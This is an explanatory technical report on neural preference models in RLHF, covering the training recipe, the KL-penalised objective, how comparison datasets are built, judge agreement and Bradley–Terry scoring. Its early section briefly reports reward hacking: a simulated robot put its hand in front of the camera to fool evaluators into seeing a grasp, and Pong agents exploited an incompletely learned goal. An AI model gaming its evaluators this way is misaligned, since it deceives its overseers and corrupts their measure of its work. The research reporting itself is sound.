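# Neural preference models in RLHF: how networks trained on human comparisons approximate human preferences, and where they fail

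## What a preference model does in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system using people's judgements of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number (the reward) for how well they turned out, and adjusts itself to earn more. The reward is easy to define in chess, since a win can count as one point and a loss as zero. Nobody has such a rule for a chatbot's answers, so developers collect comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person preferred. They then train a neural network, called a preference model, on these comparisons to predict which response people will prefer. For the rest of the training, the preference model's predictions provide the reward in place of people's judgements.

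### Why developers learn the goal from comparisons

Many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the example of teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. Staff spent two hours writing a reward formula based on backward rotation speed, height and movement. The robot trained on it did flip, but less elegantly than one trained on about 900 human choices between pairs of short video clips. Those choices took less than an hour of a person's time.

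That example comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the usual starting point for RLHF. While an agent acted in a simulated world, people picked the better of two clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long, and a network adjusted its reward estimates to fit their choices. The agent never received the task's true score. With 700 comparisons, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agent learned a good deal on most of them and did as well as ordinary training on some, but it never got past the first level of Qbert.

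Christiano and colleagues used comparisons rather than numerical scores because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) also had difficulty getting consistent scores for text. Comparing answers is also easier than writing an ideal one, especially for qualities such as tone or politeness that have no single correct version.

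Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can practically provide. Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million generated texts per run but had at most about 60,000 human judgements for a task. The network extrapolates from the human judgements to texts that people haven't judged.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues reported two ways that training on human comparisons can fail. When they gathered comparisons only at the start of training, the network learned only part of the goal. In the game Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and played endless identical rallies. In the other failure, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. This fooled the human evaluators, so even a network that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded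 the trick.

### The three steps

Ziegler and colleagues extended the method from games to language, using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the standard three-step recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and used it to make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. A real comparison can illustrate the steps. It appears in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) and comes from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback on many language models. In the prompt, a person asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other says that as of the model's last update the president is Cyril Ramaphosa, and adds that such positions change and that recent sources are worth checking. The person preferred the longer response.

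The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a large body of text. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts (for the example prompt, perhaps a single sentence naming Ramaphosa), and further training makes the model more likely to produce text like theirs. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever decides how the system acts. Here the policy is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over its possible responses to a prompt, and fine-tuning has made it a reasonable one. Developers keep a frozen copy, the reference policy, for use in the third step.

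In the second step, people compare responses and developers train the preference model. They usually take a copy of the language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Training pushes that number up for preferred responses and down for rejected ones. Suppose the network gives the Zuma answer 0.4 and the Ramaphosa answer 1.9 (invented figures). Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 1.5 translates into a predicted 82% chance that a person like those who made the comparisons will pick the Ramaphosa answer. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of their contractors and researchers, which they do not equate with human values in general.

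In the third step, reinforcement learning, the policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far any single update can move the policy. No person reads these responses, so if the policy answers the question about South Africa in some third way, only the preference model scores that answer.

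This use of the score is slightly odd, because the network learned to produce scores that predict people's choices, and the third step treats those scores as a quantity to maximize. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used the score this way in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but remarked that there was no good reason for it beyond precedent. They thought that penalizing bad responses more heavily might work better.

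### The objective

If the policy chased the score alone, it could drift towards strange text that the preference model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

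Here $x$ is a prompt from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a response, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $r(x,y)$ is the preference model's score. The objective is to maximize the expected score minus a KL penalty weighted by $\beta$.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

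The penalty is zero when the policy and the reference policy agree, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the policy usually receives the preference model's score once, at the end of the response, while the penalty builds up word by word.

As a simple example of this trade-off, suppose that only the two South Africa answers exist, that the reference policy gives each of them half the time, and that $\beta$ is 1. The reference policy's expected score is 1.15. A policy that always gave the Ramaphosa answer would score 1.9 but incur a penalty of 0.69, leaving 1.21. The best policy gives that answer 82% of the time, which yields a score of 1.63 and a penalty of 0.22, leaving 1.41. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty hardly matters, and the best policy gives the Ramaphosa answer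 almost always.

Researchers have differed over how much the penalty matters. Ziegler and colleagues used it to keep the policy's output varied, to keep the policy within the range of text where the preference model's scores were meaningful, and, in their writing tasks, to keep the text coherent, which they had not asked their judges to assess. Bai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001. Since the KL divergence in their runs was typically below 100, the penalty was typically less than a tenth of a point, and they suspected it was unnecessary. The penalty depends only on distance from the reference policy, so it restrains a real improvement as much as an exploit at the same distance, and it does not make the scores more accurate.

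Developers can also use a preference model without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues did this, mostly with N at 16, to show their human judges better responses. Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged but takes N times as much computation per answer.

The results made the method popular. Ouyang and colleagues found that their judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. An earlier result from Ziegler and colleagues is a reason for caution. Their summarisation models learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the article, yet judges rated these summaries highly, even above reference summaries written by people, possibly because a copied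 sentence is quick to check for accuracy.

### Two meanings of "preference model"

The literature uses "preference model" for two kinds of network. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a preference model takes one response and outputs one score. Bai and colleagues follow that usage, while Ouyang and colleagues call the same thing a reward model. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), a preference model takes two responses together and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. That paper and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) both distinguish this kind of model from a reward model. For simplicity, this report uses "preference model" for both kinds, "scalar reward model" for a network that scores responses one at a time, and "pairwise preference model" for a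 network that compares two.

A scalar reward model would read the Zuma answer and output 0.4, then read the Ramaphosa answer separately and output 1.9. A pairwise preference model would read both and output 0.82. For this one comparison, the two results are equivalent. Over many responses they can differ, because scalar scores always rank responses in a single order, while a group of people may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The pairwise model can represent this cycle, but it cannot score a response in isolation, so training a policy against it requires a second response for comparison.

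### Preference models in late 2026

After their initial training, language models now go through more than the three-step recipe. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture from December, Lambert (2026) lists three methods: supervised fine-tuning, preference training such as RLHF, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward, for instance by running a program's tests or comparing a mathematical answer with the known one. Lambert dates the present era of reinforcement learning to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. He also reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that all post-training, including reinforcement learning, grew from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in the last quarter of 2026. Since Lambert describes the reinforcement learning stage as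 agents practising in about a million environments, the growth probably comes more from automatic checks than from preference models.

In his account of current practice, preference models are still used, but alongside language-model judges. Training now runs over many rounds, and in each round either a reward model or a judge scores new responses. A judge is a general language model with written instructions to grade or compare answers. The two categories can overlap. For example, Munos and colleagues suggest prompting a language model to make the comparisons and then refining it on human choices, which turns a judge into a pairwise preference model.

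Each source of reward has drawbacks. *Reward Signals*, a course handout from Oakland University, describes automatic checks as exact and needing almost no resources, but confined to areas like mathematics and code. Language-model judges cover a broad range and need few resources, but are only as good as the model doing the judging. Learned reward models are also broad, but approximate. According to the handout, the leading laboratories combine all three. The South Africa question shows why they may do so. A program can check that the answer contains the right name, but no test can settle whether the advice to consult recent sources is helpful or just padding, because that depends on what people like.

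### Where the errors come from

A preference model has four sources of error. One is what statisticians call misspecification, where the model's formula cannot represent people's actual preferences. If half of all readers want the caveat about recent sources and half find it tiresome, a single score cannot represent both groups, however many comparisons the developers collect.

Estimation error comes from comparisons that are too few, noisy, or badly spread. The person who chose the Ramaphosa answer may have preferred it because it was correct, because it was longer, or because it was worded modestly about what the model knew. We can't separate these reasons from one choice, or even from a thousand if the correct answers in the data also tend to be long.

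Training the network adds its own errors. Two networks can fit the same comparisons about equally well and still score a new response differently, because they started from different weights or learned different shortcuts.

The last source is that reinforcement learning changes the policy, so the responses the preference model scores drift away from the ones people compared. The Pong agents failed this way, and their designers addressed it by continuing to collect human comparisons as the agents changed.

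## How comparison datasets are made and what they contain

A preference model learns about people only from its comparisons. The usefulness of these comparisons depends on who made them, which responses those people saw, and how much of each judgement the training data records.

### From prompt to training record

Some comparisons are judged by the person who wrote the prompt, and others by someone else. Most of the prompts for InstructGPT came from OpenAI's customers, who submitted them through a test page called the Playground, while hired contractors judged the responses. The contractors had to infer what the customer wanted from the text alone, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that contractors could get this wrong. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) hold live conversations with a model. At each turn the worker chose between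 two replies and continued from the chosen one, so a conversation typically yielded about four comparisons. These workers knew what they had meant by a question, but they may have favoured replies that agreed with them. For that reason, Lambert asks in *Preference Data* whether someone other than the prompt's writer should do the judging, a question he credits to the researcher John Schulman.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset in enough detail to follow one comparison from start to finish. The prompts come from public logs of conversations with ChatGPT. Suppose the prompt is "Who won the Euro 2024", an example from the guidelines for judges, and two different models answer it. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets the date and city right but wrongly names England.

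Three to five judges then independently rate the two responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and each writes a sentence or two explaining the choice. They may search the web but may not use a language model. Under the guidelines, judges should prefer the Spain answer even though it has more errors, because the user mainly wanted to know who won.

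Suppose the judges choose −2, −2, −1, +1 and +2 (invented figures). The team keeps the three scores that agree most, here −2, −2 and −1, and records their average, rounded to −2. It would discard the comparison if those three scores were more than two points apart, or if any judge had marked both responses as invalid. In the most common kind of training, the network receives only the fact that the Spain answer won.

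People given different instructions can choose different winners from the same two responses. While collecting InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. The preference model therefore learned a different standard from the one contractors used to grade the finished system. Bai and colleagues largely let workers decide what "helpful" meant, though they told them that "lying isn't helpful". In a separate task, they asked workers to provoke the model into bad behaviour and pick the more harmful of two replies.

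### Rankings, ratings and the reduction to one bit

A rating scores one response, such as 4 out of 5. A ranking places responses in order. The two are easy to confuse because both can be a single number, but a number on a ranking scale compares two responses. On a 5-point ranking scale, 1 might mean that response A is much better, 3 that they are tied, and 5 that response B is much better. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on rankings and keep ratings as extra information. They can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one.

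Anthropic's workers used an 8-point scale, which has no midpoint, so they could not record a tie. Anthropic told them to choose a button near the middle if two replies were equally good or bad. Bai and colleagues then dropped every comparison with the weakest level of preference and gave the rest equal weight, regardless of how strong the preference was.

OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which is quicker than judging every pair separately. Four responses yield six pairs and nine yield 36. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, so 36 of them contain much less information than 36 separate judgements would. Contractors could declare ties, which Ouyang and colleagues left out of training.

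The winning response in a comparison may not be good. Lambert points out that when both responses are wrong, the judge can still say which is less wrong.

### On-policy data

Developers prefer comparisons between responses written by their own model or a closely related one, which Lambert calls on-policy. (In reinforcement learning proper, the term means only data from the latest version of the policy.) Models have different writing habits, so a preference model trained on other models' text may have to score habits that no judge considered. If a policy often ends its answers with an offer of further help, and none of the responses in the comparisons do, the network has to score those offers without data on whether people want them.

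To deal with this, Bai and colleagues collected their data in three stages. They first collected 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, using a model that had not yet gone through RLHF. They then collected 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons between replies that an early preference model had picked by best-of-N sampling. Finally, for about five weeks, they retrained the preference models and policies roughly weekly and gave workers the new policies to evaluate, which produced another 22,000 helpfulness comparisons. Workers preferred the models trained with this last batch. As scored by the preference model itself, the batch also contained more very good replies, which the earlier data lacked. Part of the gain may have come from the workers, because Bai and colleagues suspected that they got better at the task over time.

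Lambert considers on-policy data particularly important for RLHF but says the need for it is not well documented. Part of his evidence is indirect and comes from technical reports, such as Meta's Llama 2 report, that describe many rounds of collection and training. If he is right, public datasets have a built-in weakness, because they are off-policy for nearly everyone who downloads them. The responses in HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024.

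### The main human datasets

Companies built the early datasets to train their own models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The people who wrote the posts also wrote some of the summaries, and a succession of OpenAI's models generated the rest. For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected comparisons between responses to its customers' requests, which most often asked for a new piece of text. Anthropic's data covers open-ended conversation.

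Later datasets have wider uses. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), the source of the question about the South African president, was designed for studying how people differ. It links the choices of 1,500 participants from 75 countries to their backgrounds and stated preferences, and it includes samples that match the census in Britain and the United States. HelpSteer3-Preference is for training preference models. It covers general questions, science, 14 programming languages and 13 human languages other than English. Judges needed a relevant degree for the science questions, work experience as a programmer for the programming questions, and fluency for the questions in other human languages.

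Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website that ranks models. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both bad". *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) used the site's latest public release, which has 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. The most common prompt languages are English, Polish, Russian and Chinese, and *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) found that preferences between models vary among these language groups. According to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), a release of a million conversations from the site's earlier period has no preference labels.

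*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger human collection, gathered through a public French government website that works much like Arena and opened in October 2024. By February 7, 2026, the site had collected more than 250,000 votes from unpaid visitors, who didn't need an account, and 89% of the prompts were in French. Schools and universities use the site widely, which may explain why about a third of the prompts concern science and education. The terms allow responses from proprietary models and some others to be used only for analysis and evaluation, not for training.

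| Dataset | Size | Responses written by | Judges | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | 64,832 comparisons | OpenAI models and Reddit users | Hired contractors | Stiennon and colleagues |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 33,000 prompts, 4–9 responses each | Versions of GPT-3 | About 40 contractors | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless, 2022 | About 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons | Anthropic models, mostly with 52 billion parameters | Crowdworkers, mostly in the US | Bai and colleagues |
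| PRISM, 2024 | 8,011 conversations | 21 models | 1,500 people from 75 countries | *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | 40,476 comparisons | 17 models | Over 6,400 people, including specialists | Wang and colleagues |
| Arena, 2025 release | 135,634 votes | 53 models | Visitors to the site | *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* |
| compar:IA, October 2024 to February 2026 | Over 250,000 votes | 104 models | Visitors to the site, mainly French-speaking | Termignon and colleagues |

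A dataset's size is a poor guide to what a network can learn from it, partly because users behave differently across datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined users' claims in conversations and found a larger share of valid claims in Anthropic's data than in an Arena dataset, which had more invalid claims and more users whom the paper classes as low in openness. A network could therefore learn different things about agreeing with users from the two datasets, even if the judges had the same preferences.

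Collectors have also begun to gather comparisons of things other than text. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents 6,858 comparisons between websites that AI agents built for Arena users, and 6,390 of these comparisons are public. The dataset includes only votes from people who spent between one and ten minutes using the sites.

### How often judges agree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A second group, which OpenAI hired without its usual screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the agreement evidently doesn't come from screening.

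Agreement depends heavily on how hard the comparison is. In the summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues measured how often contractors chose the summary that the researchers preferred. The rate ranged from about 65%, for the least skilled contractors comparing two summaries from the same trained policy, to about 85%, for the most skilled ones comparing a model's summary with a human-written one. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but 95% when they discussed the comparisons first. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from people noticing or weighing different things, and that discussion could often settle it.

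An agreement rate of 73% could arise in different ways. There may be a majority view on every pair, with each judge departing from it at random 16% of the time, or everyone may agree on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Distinguishing these cases requires several judgements of the same pair, and both OpenAI projects usually paid for only one. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three contractors' choices raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but they preferred to spend the money on comparing more pairs.

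Wang and colleagues report much higher agreement, but their figure isn't comparable. They use Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.89 for the whole dataset, but they calculated it after removing the outlying scores and the most disputed comparisons. Specialists judging science and code agreed about as closely as general judges did on general questions (all close to 0.90), and agreement was a little lower for the languages other than English (0.86). These figures don't show that expertise makes judgements more uniform, though it may well make them more accurate. The MultiPref dataset allows a more direct comparison of experts and non-experts. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judged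 each of its 10,461 pairs.

With only a few judges, the choice of judge can change the result. In a small test in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three non-experts judged the same 150 pairs. Two of them gave one verdict most often, for 77 and 82 pairs, but that verdict was the second most common for the third judge.

Developers disagree about whether to remove disputed comparisons. Wang and colleagues treat strong disagreement as a sign that a task was too subjective or that judges had missed something. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering usually made their preference model less accurate. Judgements that contractors felt unsure about helped less than confident ones but were still useful, and leaving out contractors with poor agreement did not help. Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, on a sample that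 Bai and colleagues suspected was poor. Bai and colleagues chose not to select workers by agreement. Workers who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores because the replies were harder to tell apart, so a filter would have penalised some of the most useful conversations.

### What the records leave out

Most comparison datasets don't include the judges' reasons for their choices. The judges of HelpSteer3-Preference wrote down their reasons, and *PrivacyAlign* (2026) collected more detail by having judges mark whether each response leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed, and describe the leaked or missing information. Ordinary training on chosen and rejected responses doesn't use these explanations or labels.

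Comparison datasets usually also lose how strongly the rater preferred one response, as Anthropic's did. They lose whether either response was good in absolute terms too, because a vote for "both bad" has no winner to train on.

The data also reflect the preferences of a small group of people. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and that three quarters of the 19 who answered a survey were under 35. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and settled the hard cases. The prompts came from customers, and for most of the project OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list. The first people on that list were OpenAI employees, which biased the group towards their contacts. Anthropic's data depended on even fewer people, since about 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of it early in the project.

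The PRISM alignment project began in response to this reliance on a narrow group of crowdworkers. Representative samples help, but they are small. Open websites attract many more people, but these people choose to take part, and Termignon and colleagues warn that this self-selection affects their results. The effect is hard to correct for because compar:IA has no accounts and collects little information about its visitors.

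Finally, a comparison can't record an error that the judge didn't notice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a judge who rewards a confident but wrong answer. Anthropic's workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, although their instructions warned that the model invented links and they could have checked by clicking. Such a choice looks the same in the data as a well-informed one. Wang and colleagues' judges could check facts online, which should catch more mistakes, but checking takes time, and many errors in code or science are harder to find than a dead link.

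### Cost and secrecy

Large developers generally buy comparisons from specialist companies that recruit and manage the judges. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. The data might arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer expects to throw away much of the first batches while both sides refine the instructions, and hopes to see its model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Judges for mathematics and coding are in such demand that buyers must book them weeks ahead. He says some suppliers have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. He thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on comparisons that never contribute to a finished model.

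This helps to explain why so little is public. According to Lambert, no open model (one whose weights anyone can download) as of 2026 comes with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He names Nvidia's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preference data. In his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, he says more mildly that very few open models come with such data. Suppliers' standard contracts often forbid publication. OpenAI published its full instructions for InstructGPT's contractors but later deleted them, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy.

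Publishing a comparison dataset is hard even for a company that wants to do it. Wang and colleagues needed an agreement with the French developer Mistral before they could release responses from two of its models. They also replaced ChatGPT's turns in the logged conversations with text from other models to keep ChatGPT's writing out of the dataset.

Because of this secrecy, outsiders usually can't check whether a company's judges followed its instructions, or whether the finished model reflects what the judges chose. They have to rely on public datasets, which may not resemble the private ones.

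### Labels written by AI

Having a language model do the judging avoids these costs. Wang and colleagues trace the practice in general-purpose datasets to late 2023, when GPT-4 replaced human judges for two of them, UltraFeedback and Nectar. Human-labelled data was of low quality at the time, and GPT-4 improved on it. But GPT-4 tended to favour its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. It also chose correctly only 86% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test, well behind the best preference models trained on high-quality human data. Those results are for an old model, and the judges of 2026 are far more capable.

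In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, a large language model scores each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the scores determine which response counts as preferred. The stated aim is to make large experiments affordable, not to replace human judgements entirely.

Other comparisons need no judge. In mathematics, developers can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. They can also have a model answer a prompt such as "describe the ocean in lowercase" with and without the lowercase requirement, then label the answer that meets it as preferred. *RightDiff* (2026) uses a mixture of sources typical of current practice. Its set of about 109,000 comparisons includes HelpSteer3-Preference, a curated collection that combines automatic filtering with human checks, and pairs of programs in which one has a deliberately inserted bug.

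All these records contain a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, but they support different claims about what a network has learned. A network trained on the program pairs learns to recognise working code, regardless of anyone's taste. A network trained on a language model's labels learns to imitate that model's judgement under the developer's written criteria. People wrote those criteria and probably helped to train the judge, but no person compared the two responses, so whether people would have made the same choices has to be tested. Forty contractors have different quirks that partly cancel out, whereas a single AI judge applies the same quirks to every comparison, and collecting more of its labels reinforces them.

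Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, despite having the strongest language models available. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Outsiders can't tell, then, how much a commercial chatbot's preference model depends on human choices.

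## How a network turns comparisons into a score

Comparison data show which response people preferred, but they don't include scores. A scalar reward model has to give each response a number, so developers train it to produce scores that account for the choices people made.

### The network

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. According to Liu and colleagues, the list has 4,096 entries in Meta's LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. The model's last layer normally converts a hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. In a scalar reward model, the much smaller layer that takes its place multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results:

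$$r(x,y)=w^\top h(x,y)+b$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is the hidden state for prompt $x$ and response $y$, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant.

The hidden state comes from the last token, usually a special marker for the end of the text. These models process text left to right, so only the last hidden state can reflect the whole response. The new layer could output a number at every token, but as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out, the standard recipe keeps only the last one, both in training and in use.

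For each comparison, the network runs twice with the same weights, once on the prompt with the chosen response and once on the prompt with the rejected one. Training then adjusts the new layer and usually the rest of the language model. Lambert reports that developers most often make only one pass through the comparisons, because further passes lead to overfitting, in which the network starts to memorise individual comparisons.

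### The formula and the loss

The Bradley–Terry model, which turns the two scores into a prediction, dates from 1952, and statisticians also apply it to sports teams and consumer products. It gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that an item wins is its share of the two strengths combined. If a response's strength is $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score, then

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

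The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the first score rises further above the second.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. Every response has a fixed true value. Each judge perceives that value with some personal bias and picks the response that seems better. The difference between a judge's biases about the two responses follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. Using a normal distribution instead gives an older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. The logistic version became popular in games such as chess because it fitted results better and was easier to calculate with.

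The loss is the number that training tries to make small. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, it is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the network gives the chosen response a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the predicted probability of the actual choice is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the person had chosen the other response, its predicted probability would have been only 0.31 and the loss 1.17.

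Training changes each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, which the gradient supplies. With $d$ for the difference in scores, the gradient is

$$\nabla L=-\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\nabla\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Each update therefore raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one, with a strength equal to the probability the network gave to the wrong outcome. In the example, that strength is 0.31. It would be 0.05 if the chosen response had scored 3 points higher than the rejected one, and 0.95 if it had scored 3 points lower.

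The gap between two scores depends on how the votes split. If 70 of 100 people prefer A to B, the 70 votes push the scores apart and the 30 votes push them together. These forces balance when the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.7, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.85. Most pairs have only one vote, so they have no opposing votes to limit the gap. The loss for such a pair keeps falling as the gap widens, which can make the network overconfident.

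### Logistic regression on differences

Statisticians would recognise this procedure as logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes from a weighted sum of features. Subtracting one score from the other gives

$$r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)=w^\top\big(h(x,y_c)-h(x,y_r)\big)$$

so the features are the differences between the two hidden states. The constant $b$ has cancelled out.

A toy network with two features illustrates this. The first feature is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the second is the answer's length in hundreds of words. Their weights are 0.6 and 0.5, and $b$ is 0.3. A correct answer of 60 words scores 1.2, and a wrong answer of 20 words scores 0.4, as in the example above. The two answers differ by 1 in the first feature and by 0.4 in the second. If a person chooses the correct answer, the update raises the two weights in proportion to 0.31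 × 1 and 0.31 × 0.4. Correctness and length now both add more to the score, though the person may not have cared about length. Only comparisons in which the longer answer loses can lower the length weight again.

In a real network, training also changes the hidden states, and therefore the features. But the last step works the same way, and the network can only learn about qualities that differ between the two responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, a network may learn about format or when to refuse, but not about subtle truthfulness.

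The size of an update also depends on how different the two hidden states are, as Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *When Distance Distracts*. Two programs that are identical except for one fatal bug may have almost the same hidden state, so the comparison barely changes the weights even when the network ranks the programs wrongly. A polite refusal and a harmful answer have very different hidden states and produce a large update. Xie and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each pair's loss by the distance between its hidden states, relative to a running average. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 80.7% for one small model and from 71.7% to 76.9% for another. Across the whole test, it rose by only 1.3 and 1.7 percentage points.

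Shared features also let the network learn from so few comparisons. Sun and colleagues contrast preference models with the Chatbot Arena ranking, where 130 models had taken part in 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 each. That is enough data to estimate a separate strength for every model. In RLHF, a typical response appears in a single comparison, so the network can score it only because it resembles other responses in the data. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a network trained this way on fixed text features approaches the true scores, apart from an unknown constant, as comparisons accumulate.

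### What the score does not mean

That constant matters in practice. Suppose we add 100 to the score of every response to one prompt. All the differences stay the same, so the predicted probabilities and the loss do too. We could add a different constant for each prompt, and no comparison between responses to the same prompt would reveal it:

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+c(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

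Scores for different prompts are not comparable. If two answers to a tax question score 1.2 and 0.4, and two poems score 7.0 and 6.2, the network predicts the same 69% preference for the higher-scoring response in both cases, because both gaps are 0.8. The poem that scores 6.2 isn't necessarily better than the tax answer that scores 1.2. The score also has no natural zero, so a negative score doesn't mean that a response is bad.

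The best model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) produced scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench. A response that scored −15 was as likely to be the chosen one in its pair as the rejected one.

The constant does no harm in some uses. Best-of-N sampling compares responses to a single prompt, so it picks the same winner whatever the constant. In the RLHF objective, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's expected score, so the best policy stays the same. But if a developer cleans a dataset by deleting every response that scores below some threshold, each prompt's arbitrary constant partly determines which responses are deleted. Wang and colleagues recommend using Bradley–Terry scores only for relative choices, such as keeping the best of ten responses to a prompt.

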